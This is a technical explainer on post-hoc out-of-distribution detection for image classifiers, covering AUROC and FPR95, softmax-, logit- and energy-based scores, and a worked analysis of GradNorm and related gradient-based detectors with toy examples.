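# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection from gradients and embedding geometry

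## What a post-hoc detector is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes the classifier learned. An image classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to every image, so it may label a photograph of a mountain as an airplane or a truck, sometimes assigning that label a high probability. A detector decides whether to accept the input as in-distribution (ID) or flag it for a person or a cautious fallback to handle. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave the task its usual experimental form and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), its name. Post-hoc detectors use an already trained network without changing its weights.

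Most post-hoc detectors work near the end of the network. The earlier layers turn an input x into a feature vector h, which might hold 768 or 2,048 activations. The last layer is linear. It multiplies h by a weight matrix W with one row per class and adds a bias b, which gives the logits z = Wh + b, one per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A detector computes a single score S(x) from some of these quantities and accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) when S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

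Setting the threshold λ so that 95% of held-out ID inputs score at or above it requires only ID data. This is convenient because nobody has a representative sample of the unknown inputs in advance.

A *semantic shift* introduces new classes, as when a classifier of animals is shown a car, while a *covariate shift* changes how known classes look, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) restricts OOD to semantic shift, with no label common to the ID and OOD sets, as does most work on post-hoc detectors. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds a "full-spectrum" setting in which altered images of known classes count as ID, so flagging the blurred dog as OOD is a mistake.

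That distinction depends entirely on the labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* formally defines a distribution as OOD when nearly all its mass falls where the training distribution has almost none. Heavily blurred dogs could meet that condition about as well as cars do, so it is unsurprising that Zhang and colleagues found the full-spectrum setting hard for every method they tried.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose twenty ID test inputs have the whole-number scores 1 to 20, while five OOD inputs score 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 8.5. Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting nineteen of the twenty, so the threshold is 2. Three of the five OOD inputs score above 2 and are wrongly accepted. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95, where lower is better) is therefore 60%.

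AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so one can compute it by counting pairs. The 20 ID and five OOD inputs here form 100 pairs. The OOD inputs score below 20, 19, 18, 17 and 12 ID inputs respectively, which makes 86 pairs and an AUROC of 86%. Random scores would give 50%.

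The same scores give an AUROC of 86%, which looks respectable, and an FPR95 of 60%, which looks bad. FPR95 depends on the lowest ID scores, which set the threshold. If the ID score of 2 were 4.2 instead, the threshold would rise to 3 and FPR95 would drop to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 86% to 88%. Real test sets hold thousands of inputs, so single inputs matter far less, but FPR95 still depends on the low tail of the ID scores.

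Differences in sign convention cause a more serious problem. The count above treats ID as the positive class, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a score that is higher for OOD inputs and treat OOD as positive. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95% of the OOD inputs. With five OOD inputs, the threshold must flag all of them, including the one at 8.5, and it then also flags eight ID inputs. This gives an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60% for the same scores.

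Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. Krumpl and colleagues model deployment as a stream that mixes ID and OOD inputs in an unknown proportion. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% flags 40 of them along with 495 ID inputs, so only roughly one in thirteen flagged inputs is OOD. The area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers also report, does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so a reported value holds only for the proportion in the test set.

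### What "post-hoc" permits

Researchers agree that a post-hoc method may not retrain the classifier, but they differ on whether it may use the training data. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, reserve the term for methods that need only the trained network, because commercial classifiers are often black boxes whose training data are confidential. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, also include detectors that first run the training data through the finished network and store statistics of the features, such as class means and covariances. They call these "calibration-time" methods, and they call methods that compute a score directly from the network's outputs or activations "inference-time" methods. The division is not strict, since they class ReAct, which clips large activations, as inference-time even though its clipping level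 comes from percentiles measured beforehand.

The term "post-hoc" is used even more loosely for detectors tuned on sample outliers. Liu, Lochman and Zach note that ODIN, an early method that perturbs the input and divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, needs OOD samples to set that temperature. Krumpl and colleagues define post-hoc detection as using no OOD samples for calibration, but they tune their detectors' hyperparameters on a validation set that contains some. This is common practice, and it is better than choosing hyperparameters on the test outliers themselves, as several earlier studies did. Zhang and colleagues use validation outliers whose classes do not occur among the test outliers. However, for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they take the validation outliers from the same source as one of the test sets.

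So a table of "post-hoc" results may compare a detector that needs only the output probabilities with one that relies on a million stored training features and another tuned on outliers. Each is legitimate for some users, but they are not interchangeable for someone who has only API access.

Training-time methods change the network's loss, architecture or training data to make ID and OOD inputs easier to separate. The gain can be large. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the same score before and after fine-tuning the network for ten epochs with a large scraped collection of outlier images. Fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 33.0% to 3.3%. Post-hoc methods give up this kind of improvement but leave the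 network unchanged, so they need no further training, don't affect classification accuracy, and don't require sample data to represent unknown inputs.

Test-time adaptation also differs from the post-hoc setting because the detector, its memory or the network changes as unlabelled test inputs arrive. An input's score can therefore depend on earlier inputs, whereas a fixed post-hoc detector always gives the same input the same score.

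### Four scores and a toy classifier

A classifier with two features and three classes is small enough to check by hand. Let the rows of W be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), with no bias. Input A has features h = (3, 1) and logits (6, 2, −4), which makes it clearly class 1. Input B has features (1, 1) and logits (2, 2, −2), so classes 1 and 2 are tied. Input C has features (3, 3) and logits (6, 6, −6), so the same two classes are tied. Its feature vector points in the same direction as B's but is three times as long.

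| Score (higher means ID) | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max pₖ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximum logit | max zₖ | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Energy | log Σ exp(zₖ) | 6.02 | 2.70 | 6.69 |
| GEN, with γ = 0.1 | −Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ | −1.70 | −2.37 | −2.02 |

MSP, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, ranks A highest but cannot separate B from C. The maximum logit cannot separate A from C. Energy ranks C above A, even though the classifier has no clear top class for C.

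That last result follows from an identity derived by Liu and colleagues, in which the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. In the physics convention, energy is low for familiar inputs, so detectors use its negative as the score, and the formula in the table already includes this sign change. Rearranging the identity gives the energy score as the maximum logit plus −log MSP. The extra term is 0.02 for A and log 2, or 0.69, for C, where two classes tie for the highest logit. At a given maximum logit, a less certain prediction therefore has a lower MSP but a higher energy score.

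Which sign works better has to be determined by experiment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes the same opposition and reports that MSP did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

GEN, short for generalized entropy, uses only the predicted probabilities, but more of them than MSP does. Each class with probability p contributes p^γ(1 − p)^γ, which is zero when p is exactly 0 or 1, and the score is the negated sum. Up to a constant, the score measures how far the predicted distribution is from uniform. The small exponent γ magnifies slight departures from a prediction that puts all the probability on one class. This lets GEN separate B from C, because class 3 has a probability of 0.009 at B and only 0.000003 at C. With a thousand classes, the same sensitivity is a problem because hundreds of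 tiny, essentially random probabilities can dominate the sum. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore keep only the 100 largest probabilities on ImageNet, with γ = 0.1.

### Why softmax can be confident about the unfamiliar

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves p unchanged. The exponential turns modest differences into probabilities close to one. A gap of 4 between the top two logits is enough to give A its 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

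The gaps between logits tend to widen as inputs move away from the training data. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and zero out negative ones, is piecewise linear. Far enough out along any straight line, the network stays within a single linear piece, where the differences between logits generally grow in proportion to distance. The last layer of the toy classifier behaves the same way. The features (1.1, 1) are close to a tie, with an MSP of about 0.55, but scaling them by thirty to (33, 30) raises the MSP to 0.998. Only exact ties, such as B and C, stay at one half at any length. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the data.

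Pixel values have a fixed range, however, so no real photograph lies arbitrarily far out, and the theorem alone cannot explain everyday failures. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports such failures in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the standard cross-entropy loss. For some random seeds but not others, the networks gave highly confident labels to SVHN images, which are photographs of house numbers. Detection by softmax entropy averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between seeds, even though the architecture, data and loss were the same.

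MSP can still detect OOD inputs when the classifier is confident on them, as long as ID inputs tend to score higher. The MNIST classifier gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because most real digits scored higher than the noise. MSP therefore ranks inputs fairly well, even though it is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct.

### What the logits add

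When many classes are similar, MSP has the opposite problem and is too low on some familiar inputs. Given a clear photograph of a dog, a classifier may split the probability among several lookalike breeds, which lowers the MSP. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum logit instead, because another plausible class does not pull it down. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes hardly overlap, the two scores performed almost equally, with an average AUROC of 90.2% for the maximum logit and 90.1% for MSP. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, the maximum logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that rise came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC went from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the training set, probably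 the case that matters most, AUROC went from 61% to 64% and FPR95 did not improve.

Energy has a similar record. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with nearly equal MSPs (1.0 and 0.99) but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over their six OOD sets, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 of an unmodified WideResNet from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on SVHN it fell slightly even though FPR95 improved by 13 points. Energy's advantage was therefore mostly around the 95% threshold rather than in the overall ranking.

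Energy's advantage over MSP did not hold on every network. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested detectors on four ImageNet architectures, where energy averaged an AUROC of 78.8%, compared with 81.2% for MSP and 85.8% for GEN. On the Vision Transformer, one of the four, energy narrowly outperformed GEN.

Liu and colleagues also defend energy on theoretical grounds, arguing that training with cross-entropy raises the score on training inputs, so a high score should go with a high density of training data. The toy classifier shows a gap in this argument. Subtract 1 from every entry of W, so that its rows become (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, −2). For any input, all three logits drop by the same amount, the sum of its two features. This leaves every probability unchanged, and therefore also MSP, GEN and the cross-entropy loss on any dataset. But the energies of A, B and C are now 2.02, 0.70 and 0.69, and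 C has gone from first place to last.

Cross-entropy constrains only the differences between logits, but energy also depends on their common level. The loss leaves that level free, so it depends on factors such as initialisation and weight decay. In practice the level often carries information, as the WideResNet results suggest, but the loss does not guarantee this.

*TriScore* (2026) addresses a narrower defect of the same kind. Some classes have systematically larger logits on ID data regardless of the input, so TriScore's energy term first subtracts each class's average ID logit. This removes a constant offset per class but not a shift that varies with the input, like the one just described. The subtraction also requires a pass over ID data and stored averages, whereas the energy score alone needs only the network.

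## GradNorm, and whether it needs gradients

The scores so far use only what the network computes on the way from an input to a prediction. Some detectors also use the *gradient* of a loss, a list of numbers describing how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. In training, backpropagation computes the gradient by carrying the error on a labelled example from the output back through the layers, and the optimiser then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a fixed step size, a longer gradient vector changes the weights more. A post-hoc detector can compute the gradient for a test input without updating the weights, and use the gradient's length as a score.

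A test input has no label, so the detector needs an artificial target in its place. The choice of target matters a great deal, because it can decide whether familiar inputs have long gradients or short ones. (ODIN also computes gradients, but with respect to the pixels, and only to perturb the input.)

### Lee and AlRegib: novel inputs need larger changes

In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) expected novel inputs to produce larger gradients than familiar ones. Suppose a classifier that has learned dogs and horses is then trained to label an image "car". If the image shows an ordinary dog, the network already has features that describe it and only needs to connect them to the new label. If the image is unlike anything in training, the network must also learn new features, so more of it has to change.

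They call a label that never occurred in training a *confounding label*. In their experiments it is a vector of ones, which marks every class as correct. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each logit as a separate yes-or-no prediction. They take the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights or biases in the network, so each input yields one number per set. In a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits, these norms were small for MNIST test images and much larger for natural images and house numbers, while the loss values for the same datasets overlapped.

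To turn each list of numbers into a score, Lee and AlRegib trained a small two-layer network to tell the ID lists from the OOD lists, using samples from the same OOD dataset that they then tested on. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this reached an AUROC of 99.8%, against 97.1% for the best version of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. With TinyImageNet as OOD, it reached 93.2%, against 99.7% for the Mahalanobis detector. The network had already seen examples of the outliers, so these results are little evidence of how well it would detect unknown ones.

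A follow-up, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), weakens the general claim somewhat. It measured the gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the gap between ID and OOD inputs was widest for MNIST and narrowed as the training data became more varied. Its detector still used OOD samples for training, yet with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD it reached only 85.8% on a ResNet and 82.1% on a DenseNet. MSP, which used no OOD samples, reached 87.7% and 87.9%.

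### GradNorm: familiar inputs are further from uniform

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, which rests on the opposite expectation. Its target is the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from u to the prediction p,

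KL(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C,

which is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction concentrates on a few classes. A confident prediction would have to change a lot to become uniform, whereas an undecided one is nearly there already. If the classifier is more confident on ID inputs, they should have the longer gradients.

The effect of the target is easiest to see in the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is p − u for the uniform target. Input A of the toy classifier has probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and nearly zero, so its derivative is (0.649, −0.315, −0.333). A *one-hot* target instead puts all the probability on the class the network predicts. The derivative is then p minus that one-hot vector, or about (−0.018, 0.018, 0.000) for A. It is small because training has already pushed the predictions for familiar inputs towards one-hot vectors.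 With a one-hot target, long gradients therefore indicate unfamiliar inputs, which reverses the trend seen with the uniform target.

Huang and colleagues tested both targets on ImageNet. They flipped the sign of the one-hot score so that a higher score meant ID for both targets. The one-hot scores of ID and OOD inputs overlapped heavily. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, the uniform target gave an FPR95 about 48 points lower than the one-hot target did.

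GradNorm and Lee and AlRegib's results do not necessarily conflict, because unfamiliar inputs can have longer gradients under one procedure and shorter ones under the other. Lee and AlRegib's all-ones target produces a different error, which at logit k is proportional to 1 − σ(zₖ), where the sigmoid σ turns a single logit into a probability. Adding 10 to every logit leaves GradNorm's error, p − u, unchanged but shrinks the all-ones error almost to nothing wherever the logits are not strongly negative. Lee and AlRegib also measured gradients at every layer, while GradNorm in its standard form uses only the last.

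### The last-layer gradient is a product

For the last layer, the gradient has a simple closed form. A small change in the weight Wₖᵢ changes the logit zₖ by hᵢ times as much and leaves the other logits alone. With a temperature T dividing the logits before the softmax, the chain rule gives

∂KL/∂Wₖᵢ = (1/T)(pₖ − 1/C) hᵢ.

The whole gradient is the matrix (1/T)(p − u)hᵀ. This is an *outer product*, a matrix in which each entry multiplies one number from the first vector by one from the second. GradNorm is the L1 norm of this matrix, that is, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values, the double sum splits into two single sums:

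S = (1/CT) · U · V, with U = Σᵢ |hᵢ| and V = Σₖ |1 − C pₖ|.

U is the L1 feature norm. V is C times the L1 distance between p and the uniform distribution, so it is zero for a uniform prediction and reaches its maximum of 2(C − 1) when one class has all the probability. The default temperature is 1.

For input A, with features (3, 1), the three rows of the matrix are (1.946, 0.649), (−0.946, −0.315) and (−1.000, −0.333). The absolute values of these entries add up to 5.19. Substituting U = 4 and V = 3.89 into the formula gives the same answer.

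| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm U | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Distance from uniform V | 3.89 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| GradNorm, UV/3 | 5.19 | 1.30 | 4.00 |
| Gradient norm with one-hot target | 0.14 | 2.02 | 6.00 |

GradNorm puts A first, C second and B last. Unlike MSP, it separates the two ties, because its score depends on the length of the features. This can also be a weakness, because V is bounded but U is not, so a tie with long enough features scores higher than a clear prediction. For example, a fourth input with features (4, 4) would score 5.33, above A.

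The last row of the table shows a further weakness of the one-hot target. The L1 norm of its gradient is 2U(1 − MSP), which decreases with confidence and increases with feature length. If familiar inputs have both high confidence and long features, as GradNorm assumes, the two effects oppose each other, which probably contributes to the overlap that Huang and colleagues observed. With the uniform target, both increase the score.

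U also depends on the scale of each feature. If we multiply the second feature of the toy classifier by ten and divide the second column of W by ten, every logit and probability stays the same for any input. But A's feature norm rises from 4 to 13 and C's from 6 to 33, so their GradNorm scores become 16.9 and 22.0, and C now ranks first. We can make such a change in a ReLU network by rescaling the weights on either side of a unit, without affecting any prediction. GradNorm therefore works only to the extent that training leaves the features on a useful scale.

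### The original results

The main experiment tested a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet against four OOD sets: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of surfaces from Textures. Huang and colleagues removed OOD classes that overlapped with ImageNet's. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.70%, compared with 71.03% for energy, 72.99% for ODIN, 76.96% for MSP and 81.69% for the Mahalanobis detector. Its lead over energy was smaller in AUROC, 86.3% to 82.7%. This was a large improvement for 2021, and GradNorm needed no training data, no outliers and almost no extra computation.

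On a DenseNet-121, GradNorm lowered the average FPR95 from energy's 51.3% to 41.0%, though AUROC rose by less than a point. With a small ResNet-20, it also had the best averages on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But its FPR95 on Places365 was worse than energy's, at 57.9% against 46.5% for CIFAR-10 and 88.7% against 82.6% for CIFAR-100.

Each factor alone was much weaker than the product. On the ResNetv2-101, the feature norm U had an average FPR95 of 71.0% and V had 73.2%, so the 16-point gain comes from combining them. They evidently make different mistakes. U did better on SUN, and V did better on iNaturalist.

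The temperature experiments provide an independent check on the formula. As T approaches zero, the softmax puts all the probability on the top class for nearly every input, so V reaches its maximum and only U can still affect the ranking. At T = 0.0625, GradNorm's average AUROC was 74.7%, the same as for U alone. At high T, V becomes proportional to the total deviation of the logits from their mean, so the score stops depending on the probabilities that the classifier outputs. The average FPR95 was 70.9% at T = 1,024, compared with 54.7% at T = 1 and 55.2% at T = 2. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results at high temperatures to V shrinking towards zero, but multiplying every score by the same small number would not change the ranking.

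The choice of layer mattered about as much. Gradients from all the weights gave an FPR95 of 69.35%, against 54.70% for the last layer alone. The block just before the last layer gave 65.1%, and the first three blocks gave between 71.7% and 74.3%. These results settle which version of GradNorm to use, but they are a crude test of what the earlier layers contain. The L1 norm over all weights is the sum of the layers' norms, so a layer with many weights or a large gradient can dominate the total whether or not it helps to separate ID from OOD.

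Huang and colleagues also varied the norm. Any such norm of an outer product splits into the same two factors, so switching from L1 to L2 means measuring both h and p − u by their L2 norms. That raised the average FPR95 over four datasets from 54.7% to 76.8%, and keeping only the largest entry raised it to 83.6%. They suggest that higher norms do worse because they give most of the weight to a few large entries. An exponent of 0.8 gave nearly the same average as L1 (55.8%), but it did far better on Textures (33.4% against 61.4%) and far worse on iNaturalist (66.3% against 50.0%).

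GradNorm also did worse on the largest models. Across five ResNetv2 networks of different depth and width, FPR95 was 56.9% for the smallest and 55.8% for the standard 101-layer version, but about 61.7% for two wider networks and 66.2% for the 101-layer network at triple width. Huang and colleagues suggest that excess parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. They tested only GradNorm in this comparison, so it is unclear whether energy or MSP would have declined on the same networks. Since the score is U times V, the decline must show up in the features or the probabilities.

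"On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild" describes GradNorm as free of hyperparameters. Users who adopt the published settings have nothing to tune, but the last layer, the L1 norm and the uniform target were still choices, and the ablations that support them use the same four OOD sets as the main result. The DenseNet and CIFAR experiments kept these settings fixed, which offers some protection against having fitted them to those four sets.

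For comparison, Huang and colleagues reproduced Lee and AlRegib's earlier detector, training it on random noise instead of real outliers. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 70.2%, much worse than GradNorm's, though it beat GradNorm by 18 points on Textures. The reverse comparison was just as lopsided. Lee and colleagues ran GradNorm on networks trained on SVHN and obtained AUROCs of 97% to 98% with a ResNet, but only 38% to 42% with a DenseNet. The DenseNet results were worse than chance, so OOD inputs tended to have larger gradients than ID inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, GradNorm's AUROC was 59.4% on their ResNet-18, whereas Huang and colleagues had obtained 96.7% with a ResNet-20.

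### The argument that gradients are unnecessary

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) used GradNorm's own analysis to argue that it doesn't need gradients. GradNorm works best on the last layer alone, where the gradient norm equals U times V up to a constant. U depends only on the features and V only on the probabilities, both of which the network computes in the forward pass. So a detector can obtain exactly the same score without a backward pass.

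The argument so far is a proof, so later experiments cannot overturn it. For a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the last-layer gradient has about two million entries, but we can compute the sum of their absolute values from 3,048 numbers. This saves little compute, since backpropagation through a single layer is already fast, but it matters more for explaining why the score works. If a score depends only on the feature norm and the output distribution, its success cannot be evidence that gradients hold special information about novelty.

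Igoe and colleagues make the further empirical claim that GradNorm succeeds only because it combines these two sources. If so, other products of this kind should perform equally well, including ones that are not the norm of any natural gradient. They tested this prediction on the same ImageNet network and the same four OOD sets, with four output terms.

| Output term | AUROC alone | AUROC multiplied by feature norm |
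|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6% | 86.4% (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| VarSum, Σ pₖ² | 79.9% | 74.8% |

Feature norm times energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets by 0.6 to 2.3 points, so the prediction held for energy. The improvement from MSP was smaller, and VarSum became worse.

VarSum's decline is odd because its formula, 1 − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), simplifies to the sum of the squared probabilities, which should behave much like MSP. Igoe and colleagues call the result unclear and suspect the large number of classes. On every OOD set, the product's AUROC is within half a point of what Huang and colleagues report for the feature norm alone, so the output term seems to have hardly varied between inputs. With a thousand classes, the sum of squares can lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1, so the code may have computed something other than the printed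 formula. For instance, subtracting each class's term from 1 before summing would give 1,000 − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is almost constant.

They also varied the norm of the features and found that a norm with exponent 0.3, multiplied by energy, reached 91.7%. As they acknowledge, this should not count as a fair result, because they picked the combination from 48 by comparing scores on the test sets.

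Using energy in the product causes its own problems. On the toy inputs, feature norm times energy gives 24.1 for A, 5.4 for B and 40.2 for C. The feature norm widens the lead that energy already gave C over A, whereas GradNorm puts A first. The common level of the logits, which training leaves free, can also change the effect of the feature norm. If that level is low enough, energy becomes negative, and a longer feature vector lowers the score instead of raising it. GradNorm avoids this problem because V depends only on the probabilities. The higher AUROC on ImageNet reflects how that network's features and logits behave, and it gives no reason to expect the same order elsewhere.

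### Small datasets, and a score that should be zero

On small datasets, including the feature norm made detection worse on average. Igoe and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the other two datasets as OOD for each network, for six pairings in total. The distance from uniform alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, VarSum 93.3% and MSP 93.2%. GradNorm, which multiplies the distance from uniform by the feature norm, averaged 90.6%.

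The average combines opposite effects. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, multiplying by the feature norm raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. For SVHN against MNIST, it lowered it from 81.1% to 73.5%. A detector that always applies the same product can therefore improve detection on one pair of datasets and worsen it on another.

It also seems easy to get a respectable AUROC on these pairings. One gradient score in the comparison is the squared norm of the average gradient of log pₖ, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. Since pₖ times the gradient of log pₖ is the gradient of pₖ, the weighted average is the gradient of Σ pₖ. That sum always equals one, so the score is zero for every input. Yet its reported AUROCs are 72.5% with all layers and 74.1% with the last layer. Rounding or sampling error must have produced them, presumably because such errors grow with the size of the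 individual gradients. Differences of a point or two between scores on this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

### ExGrad

Igoe and colleagues proposed their own gradient score, ExGrad, to show that GradNorm's loss was not essential. ExGrad takes each class in turn as the label, computes the norm of the resulting gradient, and averages the norms using the predicted probabilities as weights. GradNorm instead averages the gradients with equal weights for all classes, then takes the norm.

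For the last layer this factorises too. Taking class k as the label gives a gradient with an L1 norm of 2(1 − pₖ)U, by the same calculation as for the one-hot target. The weighted average is therefore

ExGrad = (2/T) · U · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

The sum is near zero for a confident prediction and close to one for a uniform prediction over many classes, so a high value suggests an OOD input. (Negating the sum would match the convention that higher means ID.) On the six small pairings, ExGrad's average AUROC was 92.5%, two points above GradNorm's. On ImageNet it was only 69.4%, while GradNorm's was 86.4%.

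The formula may explain the collapse, because ExGrad treats long features as a sign of novelty, whereas on ImageNet they are a sign of familiarity. In the toy classifier, B and C have nearly the same probabilities, but ExGrad scores C as more novel (6.0 versus 2.0) because its features are longer. On small datasets, the classifier is often so confident that the sum varies by orders of magnitude and outweighs the feature norm. With a thousand classes and less confident predictions, the two factors interfere more. Igoe and colleagues mention that the two terms trend in opposite directions but do not explain the collapse.

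ExGrad partly supports their case, since it is a different gradient score with a different rationale and can match GradNorm on easy tasks. It also shows that combining feature norm and output is not enough, because the two must also rank the same inputs as familiar.

### BatchGrad

The factorisation does not address the original idea of Lee and AlRegib, which concerned the whole network. Igoe and colleagues call it the *feature-extraction hypothesis*: if learning an input requires a large change to a well-trained network, the input must be novel, because most of a deep network is devoted to extracting features and those should already serve familiar inputs well. (They describe Lee and AlRegib's loss as cross-entropy against a uniform distribution, though the original uses binary cross-entropy with the all-ones label.)

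They object that the gradient at a single input does not measure what the hypothesis requires. The network could make its prediction for one image uniform without learning anything about images, by making its output uniform for every input and forgetting how to classify. A loss computed on that image alone would not distinguish this from learning. A fair test needs a loss that rewards learning the new input while still classifying the old ones.

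BatchGrad is an attempt at such a loss. It adds one labelled training image per class to ExGrad's loss. Igoe and colleagues reasoned that if large gradients reflect the need for new features, BatchGrad should work better with the gradients of all layers than with those of the last layer alone. But its average AUROC over the six small pairings was 78.7% with all layers and 92.5% with the last layer.

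The separate pairings tell a different story from the average:

| ID network | OOD set | BatchGrad, all layers | BatchGrad, last layer | ExGrad, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 84.3% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

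The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version of BatchGrad dropped to chance. On the other four pairings, the two versions average 92.9% and 92.8%. ExGrad reached about 92% using the gradients of all layers in the same CIFAR-10 network, so the deeper gradients are not useless. Adding the training images ruined BatchGrad's score. They contribute a gradient unrelated to the test input, and if it is large, it can outweigh the part that is related.

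BatchGrad does not support the feature-extraction hypothesis, because the deeper layers added nothing on the four pairings where the method worked. It is also only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the results come from a single network and may reflect a technical failure.

### What the identity leaves open

The proof that GradNorm needs no backward pass applies only to the last layer. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is also an outer product, of the activations entering that layer and an error signal passed back from the later layers. The error signal depends on the weights of all the later layers and on which of their units are active for this input, so h and p generally don't determine it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum of such products, and the norm of that sum does not split into two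 factors.

Taking the norm also discards the gradient's direction, which shows which weights would change. Igoe and colleagues accordingly allow that gradients may contain useful information, and conclude only that any the methods they examined had extracted was easier to get in other ways.

Later work has concentrated on the directions of gradients. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compute the gradient of the energy with respect to all the weights, then reduce it to a short vector that they use like an ordinary feature vector. The reduction works because images of the same class have gradients that point in similar directions. On ImageNet, they average the gradients of each class over a sample of 50,000 training images, which gives 1,000 directions. They then describe each test gradient by its components along these directions.

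Two familiar detectors, the energy score and ReAct, which clips large activations, did better on the short gradient vectors than on the original features. On a ResNet-50, replacing features with gradients lowered the average FPR95 from 57.5% to 27.9% for the energy score and from 30.7% to 23.0% for ReAct. If these figures are right, the gradients contain much information that the features do not.

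The results on Places make that doubtful. With the ResNet-50, every output-based gradient score has an FPR95 of exactly 0.00% on Places, while on SUN, which consists of similar scenes, their FPR95 ranges from 45% to 68%. With the three other networks, the range on Places is 35% to 68%. Wu and colleagues take the perfect score as a sign of a large disparity in gradient space, but a difference in how the images were prepared seems at least as likely. Without Places, energy still improves when computed from gradients instead of features, from an average of 54.8% to 37.2%, but ReAct no longer does, averaging 29.8% with features and 30.7% with gradients.

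The gains were smaller on the other networks. Energy improved from 58.9% to 55.1% on a MobileNet and from 29.2% to 26.9% on a Vision Transformer, and stayed level on a DenseNet. The comparison is also uneven because energy needs logits. The network's own last layer provides these for the features, but Wu and colleagues had to train a new linear layer with labelled data for the gradients, and part of any gain could come from that layer. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this problem because it needs no logits, and it improved with gradients on all four networks. On two of them, however, the version with features performed at chance level, so it was easy to improve on.

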